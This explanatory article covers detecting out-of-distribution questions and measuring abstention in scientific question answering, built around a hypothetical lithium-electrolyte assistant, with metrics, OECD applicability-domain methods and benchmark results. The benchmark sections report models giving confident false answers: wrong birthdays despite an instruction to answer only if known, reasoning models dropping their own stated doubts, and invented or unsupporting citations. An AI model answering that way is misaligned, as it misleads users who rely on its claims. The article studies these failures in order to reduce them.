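# Out-of-distribution questions and answers in scientific question answering: detection and handling

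## What it means for a scientific question to be out of distribution

Most systems that answer questions in ordinary language now rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Systems for scientific use often add retrieval, in which the program first looks up passages in a fixed collection of documents, called its knowledge base, and gives them to the model with the question. With or without retrieval, the system can write a fluent answer even when it has no basis for one.

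Researchers call a question out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the reference set, the questions or documents that represent what the system should handle. A question that resembles the reference set is in distribution. OOD detection means trying to identify OOD questions, often so that the system can abstain from giving a definite answer by refusing, saying it does not know, or saying what is missing.

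### Six questions for an electrolyte assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers questions using a collection of papers on lithium-battery electrolytes, the materials that carry lithium ions between a battery's electrodes. Users ask it six questions.

- The in-scope question: how does vinylene carbonate, a common additive, change the film that forms on a graphite electrode?
- The sodium question: which salt conducts best in a sodium battery at −20 °C?
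- The dose question: how much ibuprofen can a six-year-old take?
- The made-up additive: what concentration of fluoroxaline carbonate works best? (The name is an invention. There is no such compound.)
- The new paper: what cycle life did a certain group report in a paper that came out last month, after the collection closed?
- The open question: which electrolyte will let a lithium-metal battery run for thirty years? Suppose that nobody has yet found out.

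Neither the sodium question nor the dose question is about lithium batteries. The sodium question is near OOD because chemists measure many of the same properties in sodium and lithium electrolytes, while the dose question is far OOD. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* for a model that summarises news. They trained it on BBC articles, then treated articles from other publishers as near OOD and casual dialogues as far OOD.

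The other three questions are within the assistant's subject and use its vocabulary. The question about the made-up additive rests on a false premise, which is confined to the additive's name. The question about the new paper has an answer, but the system lacks it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Messi plays for and may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question is the same as before, but the correct answer has changed. This is called concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In covariate shift, the inputs change but that relation does not. Last month's paper could similarly make a figure in the collection out of date.

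*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists several grounds for abstaining, including ambiguous questions, missing context, and questions beyond what any human or model could know, such as the open question. Adding last month's paper to the knowledge base would make the new-paper question answerable, but no existing document answers the open one.

### Low density under a reference distribution

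The formal definition uses p(x), the probability density of question x under the reference distribution. This density is high for common kinds of question and low for rare ones. A question is OOD if p(x) < ε, where ε is a small cutoff that somebody has to choose. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for text.

A density cutoff measures how rare a question is, which is different from whether it comes from another distribution. A question about electrolytes for a probe at −80 °C may be very rare among battery chemists and still come from a battery chemist with an ordinary purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an input can fall in a low-density region without any shift in the distribution.

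A bigger difficulty for language models is deciding what p should refer to. The training data is the obvious candidate, but it covers so much of the web that the boundary between in and out of distribution has become blurry, as Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. The training data for the model behind the electrolyte assistant probably mentions sodium batteries and ibuprofen many times. Researchers must go to great effort to create a clear out-of-distribution case. To ensure that a typo would be new to the model, the experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) needed a model trained from scratch, character by character, on machine-written children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes.

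Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average developer's transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the most opaque areas. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Enforcement began that August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). More summaries may follow, but because they describe sources in bulk, they would not provide the value of p(x) for a specific question, such as one about vinylene carbonate.

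So in practice, OOD means unlike a reference set that the builder has chosen. Shaheen and Mendelson, for example, start from the scope of an assistant, collect examples of requests within it, and score new requests by how far they depart from those examples. Whether a question is OOD then depends on the reference set rather than the model. Adding fifty sodium papers to the set would bring the sodium question into distribution without changing the model's parameters.

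A reference set of questions also doesn't capture everything that can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data but still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes. An assistant that does well on multiple-choice questions about electrolytes may do badly when a user asks it to plan an experiment on the same electrolytes.

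### Distribution and competence

Competence is whether the system would answer a question correctly. It varies separately from familiarity, so the system won't necessarily get an unfamiliar question wrong. The table shows where the six questions might fall for an assistant built on a strong general model. To answer correctly, the assistant must say that the made-up additive does not exist and that nobody knows the answer to the open question.

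| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The in-scope question | The made-up additive, if the assistant supplies a concentration; the new paper, if it supplies a figure; the open question, if it names a winner |
| Unfamiliar | The sodium question and the dose question, if the model's general training covers them | The same two questions, if it does not |

OOD detection alone is therefore not enough. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would stop the sodium and dose questions, which the model may well get right, and let through the three for which the system has no answer. There can still be good reasons to stop a question about a child's medicine, but those depend on the assistant's purpose rather than its error rate.

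The literature has distinguished detecting errors from detecting OOD inputs, at least in principle, for a decade. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats them as related problems and tests one signal on both, the probability that a classifier gives to its top choice. That probability tends to be lower for both errors and OOD inputs, which explains why people confuse the two problems. Li and colleagues show that the signal can fail. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence, because the features that separate cats from dogs don't help it recognise that an aeroplane is neither. It may also give low confidence to an ordinary picture of an ambiguous animal. Their argument concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and a language model has much wider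 training, but its confidence in an answer is still different from its familiarity with the question.

Some work on language models focuses on whether the model can answer a question correctly rather than on how unusual the question looks. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) takes tasks that a model can do and changes details that should not matter, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. These changes lower the model's accuracy, and the paper tries to predict which individual answers are correct.

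### Noise and lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty about an answer comes from noise in the data. For example, ten papers might report ten different conductivities for the same electrolyte because nobody recorded how much water the samples held, and an eleventh paper of the same kind would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the collection contains one paragraph on sodium salts and twenty more papers would resolve the uncertainty. Hofmann and colleagues link OOD inputs to epistemic uncertainty.

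In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for classifiers that can decline to answer. They separate ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training examples. They give two reasons why more data may not resolve ambiguity. The inputs may omit something relevant, such as the water content above, or the model may be too simple to express the true relation, which is strictly speaking a fault in the model rather than noise.

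The difference between novelty and ambiguity affects where a check can go. A gate is a check that either passes or blocks a question before the system writes an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a gate that uses no information from the model typically detects only novelty. Detecting ambiguity requires information from the model, such as its confidence in a prediction.

Both ideas are much older than language models. Novelty rejection comes from the statistics of outliers, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats outlier, anomaly and novelty detection as closely related to OOD detection. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules have their own version, called the applicability domain. The reject option goes back to Chow (1957), who worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that recognise printed characters. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025)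 states Chow's rule as declining whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for declining and the penalty for an error is 1. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so declining is better once 1 − p exceeds λ. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should decline when the probability of its most likely label is below 80%.

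### Answers can be out of distribution too

An OOD output is an answer unlike those that the system gives when it is reliable. When Ren and colleagues gave their BBC-trained summariser articles from CNN, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A reader can see that something has gone wrong without checking the summary against the article. Similarly, the electrolyte assistant's sound answers might name a compound, a quantity and a paper, so if it answered the sodium question with "See the supporting information", the answer alone would suggest a problem.

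The answer gives no warning when the system makes up something plausible. For example, "two per cent by weight" is a normal answer to a question about an additive, even if the additive does not exist.

### Scores and measures

Most methods first turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An OOD score then measures how far a question or answer is from the reference set. The figures in the table are invented.

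| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A list of numbers that represents a text | The sodium question lands nearer to the in-scope question than the dose question does |
| OOD score | A number that is higher when an item looks less like the reference set | In-scope question 0.1, sodium question 0.4, dose question 0.9 |
| AUROC | The probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random in-distribution one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | OOD items score 0.4 and 0.9, the others 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5; the OOD item is higher in five of the six pairs, so 0.83 |
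| FPR95 | The rate of false positives at the threshold that catches 95% of the true positives; lower is better | A threshold that flags 95 of 100 OOD questions also flags 30 of 200 in-distribution ones, so 15% |
| Coverage | The share of questions that the system answers | 80 answers to 100 questions, so 80% |
| Selective risk | The error rate among the questions that the system answers | 8 of those 80 answers are wrong, so 10% |

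Published AUROC values depend heavily on how much the OOD items differ from the training data. One score that Ren and colleagues tested, using a summariser trained on BBC articles, measures how far an article's embedding lies from those of the training articles. It reached 0.995 on casual dialogues but only 0.651 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Applied to the summaries instead, the same kind of distance reached 0.944 on that news set. Hofmann and colleagues also used a summariser trained on BBC articles, but they got a higher value from the articles (0.69) than from the summaries (0.63). Whether the question or the answer gives the better signal seems to depend on details of the set-up.

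FPR95 needs more care because researchers disagree about which class is positive. In the table's example, OOD questions are positive, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution questions that the system stops by mistake. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) instead treats in-distribution items as positive. Its threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD items that are also accepted. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows that convention. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies that cite one another yet switch between the two conventions without explanation.

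The gap between the conventions can be large. Suppose 90% of OOD questions score above every in-distribution question, and the remaining 10% are lookalikes whose scores have the same distribution as those of in-distribution questions.

- With in-distribution as positive, the threshold passes 95% of the good questions and also 95% of the lookalikes, which are a tenth of the OOD questions. FPR95 is 9.5%.
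- With OOD as positive, the threshold must catch half of the lookalikes to reach 95%, and so it stops half of the good questions too. FPR95 is 50%.

AUROC is 0.95 under either convention, provided that the direction of the score switches along with the positive class.

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Improving AUROC and FPR95 can make coverage and selective risk worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are about sodium, the unfamiliar topic, and that the assistant would answer all 20 correctly but get 10 of the other 80 wrong. Without a gate, it has full coverage and a selective risk of 10%. A gate that stops every sodium question and nothing else has an AUROC of 1, but it cuts coverage to 80% and raises selective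 risk to 12.5%.

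## Setting the scope and collecting test questions

A gate that blocks sodium questions makes sense only if the builder had a reason to leave sodium out of the reference set. The builder can base that set on the documents in the knowledge base, questions users have already asked, a written list of topics, or the system's measured accuracy on each topic.

### What to use as the reference set

Documents are the easiest choice because the builder has them before the first user arrives, and a retrieval system draws its evidence from them. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) count a question as OOD if a fixed knowledge base cannot support an answer. They treat policy restrictions on answering separately, so a harmful question can still be in distribution. One problem with using documents is that they mention many things in passing. A review of lithium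 salts might compare them with sodium salts in one paragraph, which would bring a question about sodium salts close to the collection without giving the assistant enough to answer it.

Logged questions show how people phrase their questions, which papers do not, but some may fall outside the intended scope. If one user in twenty asked about medicines, treating the whole unlabelled log as in-distribution would make medicines count as in-distribution. It can also be a mistake to treat a whole set of questions as OOD. When 4chan users attacked a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot, its knowledge base could answer some of the questions they sent, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 of them by hand.

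A written list of topics can define what the assistant is for. It can exclude children's medicine, for example, even if the model would get the dose right. But lists tend to be vague about borderline topics. "Lithium-battery electrolytes" might or might not include the polymer film that the electrolyte soaks into, so somebody has to write down examples of what is in scope and what is not.

Measured accuracy is the closest proxy for competence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set the scope of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. On a public benchmark, the reward model preferred the better answer 98% of the time in chat but only 58% of the time in reasoning, so the paper defines chat as in distribution and reasoning as OOD. The drawback is having to grade answers on every topic, and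 to do it again whenever the model changes. Small samples also leave accuracy uncertain. If the assistant gets 18 of 20 sodium questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The builder of the electrolyte assistant could reasonably base the initial scope on the documents, add a short list of exclusions such as medicine, and bring in logged questions once a chemist has labelled them. The builder can then use accuracy by topic to find where the boundary is wrong. If a larger sample confirmed that the assistant answers sodium questions as accurately as lithium ones, there would be little reason to exclude sodium.

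### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have dealt with this problem for decades in models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. Regulators sometimes rely on these predictions when they have no experimental data. In November 2004, the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles for judging such models, the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. The third is "a defined domain of applicability", included because each model is a simplification that works only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms.

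OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) defines a model's domain as the range of chemical structures and predicted values in which the model has a given reliability. Its example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. The training set is ethanol (2 carbon atoms), propanol (3), butanol (4), hexanol (6) and heptanol (7). Pentanol (5) is inside the domain, while methanol (1) and octanol (8) are outside because their molecular weights are outside the training set's range.

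A common alternative to checking the range is to calculate leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training set. The general formula is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Here x is a column holding a 1 followed by the new chemical's descriptors, the numbers that the model uses to represent it, and X is a table with one such row for each training chemical. With a single descriptor, the formula becomes

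h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training chemicals, x is now the new chemical's descriptor value, the xᵢ are the training values and x̄ is their mean. The usual cutoff is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. A chemical with a higher leverage is probably outside the domain.

In the alcohol example, the number of carbon atoms can replace molecular weight because each additional carbon adds the same amount. The five training values have a mean of 4.4, their squared distances from the mean add up to 17.2, and the cutoff is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

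| Alcohol | Carbon atoms | Leverage | Range check | Leverage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentanol | 5 | 0.2 + 0.36/17.2 = 0.22 | Inside | Inside |
| Methanol | 1 | 0.2 + 11.56/17.2 = 0.87 | Outside | Inside |
| Octanol | 8 | 0.2 + 12.96/17.2 = 0.95 | Outside | Inside |
| Nonanol | 9 | 0.2 + 21.16/17.2 = 1.43 | Outside | Outside |

The two checks give different results for methanol and octanol, partly because five chemicals are too few for the cutoff to be strict. No training chemical can have a leverage above 1, so a cutoff of 1.2 would never flag one. The OECD guidance gives the realistic example of a one-descriptor model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, with 86 training chemicals. Its cutoff is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07, and six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it.

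Leverage depends only on the descriptors, so it can miss a chemical that is unusual in some other way. The guidance gives the example of esters, which normally act on fish as narcotics. A halogen atom next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the compound react with large biological molecules and greatly increases its toxicity. If no training chemical had that arrangement, the prediction could be badly wrong even though the leverage was low. The question about the made-up additive is similar because only the name is unusual. The guidance also warns that a prediction can be unreliable inside the domain or reliable outside it. Likewise, whether a question is in distribution doesn't determine whether a model can answer it correctly.

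OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has regulators assess the domain and the reliability of each prediction separately. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, they should normally disregard the prediction, though they may keep it if nobody can run the experiment and they still need a number. If the substance is near the boundary, they should decide based on the reliability assessment. An electrolyte assistant could follow the same rule by stopping the dose question and judging the sodium question on the evidence for its answer. The framework also notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance, but the model then covers fewer chemicals, much as a stricter gate lowers coverage.

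### Finding questions outside the scope

The easiest way to get OOD questions is to take them from other fields. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues worked with 16 subject domains, and for each one they drew an equal number of questions from the others to serve as OOD. This yields hundreds of questions with almost no labelling, but most of them are far OOD and easy to detect.

Adjacent subfields give harder questions. For the electrolyte assistant, these subfields might be sodium batteries, supercapacitors and fuel-cell membranes, which share much of the vocabulary of lithium electrolytes. A chemist needs to check whether these questions are correctly labelled as out of scope, because some, such as how to dry a common solvent, have the same answer in both fields.

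Recent papers provide questions like the one about last month's cycle life. The builder should use papers that came out after both the model's training cutoff and the date the collection closed. If the collection closed in June but the model's training data runs to September, the training data may include a July paper that the collection lacks. Web access also matters, because a simple search can answer some questions that a closed system cannot. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested seven AI agents on 40 mathematics problems whose solutions had appeared during 2026. No agent solved more than 7 without outside sources, but the best solved 27 with the live web, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

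The builder can also invent entities, such as fluoroxaline carbonate. Searching chemical databases and trade names first helps confirm that the compound doesn't exist. Each question about an invented compound also needs a counterpart of the same form about a real but obscure one. Otherwise, an assistant could get full marks by rejecting every rare name.

### Questions written by a language model

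A language model can write OOD questions in any quantity. Abbas and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B to generate OOD texts for training a detector. For near OOD, they put in-distribution examples in the prompt and asked for texts from the same domain but a different class. For far OOD, they had no suitable examples, so they had the model write a few and put those in a second prompt. After filtering out repetitive and badly formed texts, they trained a smaller model to sort texts into two ordinary classes, such as toxic and harmless, and a third class for OOD. They tested it on existing datasets rather than on the synthetic texts.

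The experiments covered nine pairs of in-distribution and OOD data. The table gives FPR95 for eight of them. In-distribution is the positive class, so each figure is the percentage of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts. The last column shows the best result from four standard scores that need no OOD training data.

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | Trained on synthetic OOD | Trained on actual OOD | Best standard score |
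|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | School mathematics (far) | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| Online comments | Python exercises (far) | 0 | 0 | 80.8 |
| Online comments | Film reviews (near) | 10.2 | 0.1 | 61.9 |
| Online comments | Statements about social groups (near) | 12.7 | 4.8 | 83.8 |
| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | School mathematics (far) | 0 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | Python exercises (far) | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
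| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 55.8 | 22.0 | 89.7 |
| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 66.4 | 50.6 | 91.7 |

On the ninth pair, the reward model's chat and reasoning data, the detector was right 94.8% of the time after training on synthetic data and 95.2% after training on actual OOD data.

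These are good results for a method that needs no OOD data at the start. One objection to synthetic questions is that they are too easy to tell apart from in-scope ones. A language model asked for off-topic questions tends to write obviously off-topic ones, and few that would make an expert hesitate. The table offers some indirect support for this objection. On far pairs, detectors trained on synthetic data did as well as those trained on actual data, but on near pairs they accepted between 8 and 34 percentage points more of the OOD texts. Some of that difficulty comes from overlap between categories, since even the detector trained on actual data accepted half of the texts on discrimination and hate speech.

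Clean separation is a bigger problem when the builder tests on synthetic questions. Abbas and colleagues found the weakness on near pairs because they tested on other data. A builder who tests only on synthetic questions might get an FPR95 near zero and miss the detector's weakness on borderline cases.

Differences in style can also make a test too easy. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied how OOD questions affect a complete system, using 150 COVID-19 questions rephrased by GPT-4o as the in-distribution items and 150 OOD items from the 4chan attack. A detector could separate much of that set by tone alone. One remedy is to have the same model rewrite both halves. Another is to change an in-scope question as little as possible, for example by replacing a lithium salt with its sodium counterpart. A chemist then decides whether the result is still in scope.

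### When "nobody knows" stops being true

Some test questions are unanswerable because nobody has found the answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 of these from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers began with about three million unanswered questions and kept only those that were at least two years old, had attracted views and votes, and had no replies at all. Language models and human reviewers then removed questions that were unclear or too easy. The paper acknowledges that a question with no reply on one site may still have an answer elsewhere. The researchers also check whether questions have since received accepted answers, and may replace those that have.

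Such labels can expire quickly, as one did in 2026. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows. For decades mathematicians knew only that it was at least 2 and below an upper bound that had slowly fallen to about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. A test author in the summer of 2026 could reasonably have marked "nobody knows" as the right response. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a paper that OpenAI released on 24 November, whose main theorem states that the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a proof-checking language. A test that kept the old label would now penalise an assistant for answering 9/4 and reward one that abstained.

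There are other such cases. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Yao and colleagues found 110 mathematics problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and had solutions by the autumn. According to the solution materials, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of them. When they reviewed an earlier version of their 90-problem benchmark, Yao and colleagues had to move four problems from open to solved. They also removed two supposedly new solutions, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because somebody had refuted it.

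So a question's age gives little protection against its label expiring, and each label needs a date and a source. In the larger OpenFrontiers collection of 12,151 problems, each status has a date and records what the source claimed rather than what the researchers verified. The researchers labelled 46% of the problems "unassessed" instead of assuming they were still open. Mathematics makes up 93% of that collection, so it is weak evidence of how fast labels expire in chemistry. Directly confirming that a battery lasts thirty years takes thirty years, but accelerated ageing tests could give a convincing answer much sooner.

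Labels on invented entities can expire too, since a chemist might one day synthesise a compound that the builder made up.

### A test set for the electrolyte assistant

A first test set of 600 questions might look like this. The counts are suggestions. Most of the OOD questions are near the boundary because that is where detectors differ.

| Questions | Count | Where they come from | When to recheck the label |
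|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, with an answer in the collection | 200 | Half from user logs, half from chemists reading the papers | When the collection changes |
| Real but obscure compounds, with an answer in the collection | 50 | Partners for the invented additives | When the collection changes |
| Adjacent subfields | 100 | Papers and forums on sodium batteries, supercapacitors and fuel cells | When the scope changes |
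| Borderline rewrites | 75 | A language model changes in-scope questions; a chemist keeps those that fall outside | When the scope changes |
| Remote fields | 50 | Existing question sets on medicine, law and history | When the scope changes |
| Invented additives | 50 | A chemist, after a database search | Once a year |
| Papers too new for the system | 50 | Papers later than both the collection and the model's training data | At every update of either |
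| Open questions | 25 | Recent reviews that list unsolved problems | Every three months |

Each question needs one label for whether it is in distribution and another for whether the system has a basis to answer it. If the first three months of user logs contain too few good questions, chemists can write more and replace those later. To calculate AUROC on scope, the builder would compare the 225 questions from adjacent subfields, borderline rewrites and remote fields with the 250 that are in scope and answerable. The other 125 are on topic, but the assistant cannot answer them as asked, so they should not count for or against a topic detector.

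Results for the smaller groups will be rough. A rate of 50% measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and on 25 questions it is about 20. There are few open questions because an expert has to search the literature each time they are rechecked.

The builder should also keep the questions used to tune the detector separate from those used in the final test. According to the OECD framework, using test chemicals while developing a model is very likely to make its predictions look better than they are. An in-scope question and its borderline rewrite should go in the same set, as should all questions from the same paper.

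## How well models decline by themselves

The simplest way to handle a question that the system has no basis to answer is to tell the model to say when it doesn't know. This needs no extra software, so a gate or checker is worth adding only if it works better. But the instruction doesn't always work. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible but false statement like this a hallucination.

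### Questions with no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Three of the benchmark's six reasons to abstain match the electrolyte assistant's problem questions: a false premise (the made-up additive), outdated information (the new paper) and an answer that nobody knows (the open question). The other three are missing context, unclear intent and matters of opinion.

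A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not. Abstentions include saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, and answering with enough caveats. If the electrolyte assistant wrote that 2% is typical for such additives but that it could find no record of this one, that response would probably count as an abstention.

To check this judge, the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and kept half for the final test. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 88% of the time. It identified 83% of the true abstentions, but 14% of the responses it marked as abstentions were not abstentions. Its prompt also includes the benchmark's label for whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias the verdict. Given these errors and the possible bias, a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

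The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average, 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Model size made almost no difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. On most datasets the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

The kind of question mattered much more. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 95% on questions about out-of-date information, 79% on questions with unknown answers and 53% on questions with false premises. The 95% figure overstates how often the model declines, because an approximate answer with a note about the model's cutoff date counts as an abstention. At a recall of 53%, the model would give a straight answer to the question about the made-up additive about half the time.

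Results on science and medicine were uneven. Recall fell to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions also stripped of context, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 53% of the time and OpenAI's o1 78%. One of the stripped GPQA questions asks only where "they" met and where "the chain" is heading, followed by four pairs of places in or around a cell. The model s1.1 chose the ribosome and the proteasome, and justified this by describing how cells destroy faulty proteins. Both sets are multiple-choice, which may push models to pick an answer, so models might do better on questions that chemists ask in their own words.

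### Does reasoning help?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models were worse at noticing that a question has no answer.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
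| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, and it also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Asked only "How many bolts in total does it take?", s1.1 wrote that it needed more context and that the question might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, then answered 1,000,000.

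The 2025 result doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported that the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined short factual questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models showed the reverse. The effect probably depends on how the developer trained the model, so the builder of the electrolyte assistant should test a candidate model with reasoning on and off.

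### Obscure facts

A model can also lack the answer to a valid question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declining neither adds nor subtracts. A model that always declines scores 0, and so does one that is right as often as it is wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right:

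hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. On the harder set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

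These models differ widely in a way that the net score doesn't show. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the highest accuracy of any model, so its score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong. The other values for Gemini 4 Carbon are derived from its published score and hallucination rate of 11%.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
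| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Selective risk, counting partial answers as abstentions | 7% | 24% |

So when Fable lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it usually guesses, while Carbon usually declines. Fable's extra right answers may be worth having if chemists check every figure before using it. Carbon looks better when a wrong concentration could waste a month in the laboratory, although it leaves over a third of the questions without a full answer.

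The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was below the top three, which means it got no more than about 48% right. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small knows few obscure facts, so it probably achieved that rate by declining nearly everything.

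Artificial Analysis also gives net scores by domain, and colours each score by how the model compares with others in that domain. The colours can help a builder choose a model for science questions, but they don't show whether models do worse on science than on law. The science domain also includes engineering and mathematics, so a model's score there only roughly indicates how well it will handle questions about electrolytes.

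Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to compare obscure facts with invented ones, asking, for example, who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations and who wrote a paper that doesn't exist. Models tended to decline the questions about invented papers and artworks but to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the training data contains nothing consistent about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess seem worthwhile.

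If that carries over to chemistry, a real additive that appears in two papers could be more dangerous than fluoroxaline carbonate. The result for invented names is more encouraging than the 53% recall on false premises, perhaps because Fan and colleagues used newer and larger models.

### Claims with references

Models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones. The main part of HalluHard tests long answers in conversations on law, research, medicine and coding. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little cited and half very well known. The medical questions come from published guidelines.

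Each model answers a first question and two follow-ups, and must cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then picks five claims from each answer and looks up their sources, in full text where possible. It checks that the reference exists and has the right details, and that it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The program agreed with human annotators on 97% of the references and 88% of the decisions about support.

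The table gives the results on research questions. The last column is the difference between the first two, because a claim that fails despite having a sound reference must have failed because the reference doesn't support it.

| Model | All failed claims | Reference invented or wrong | Real reference that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
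| The same with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
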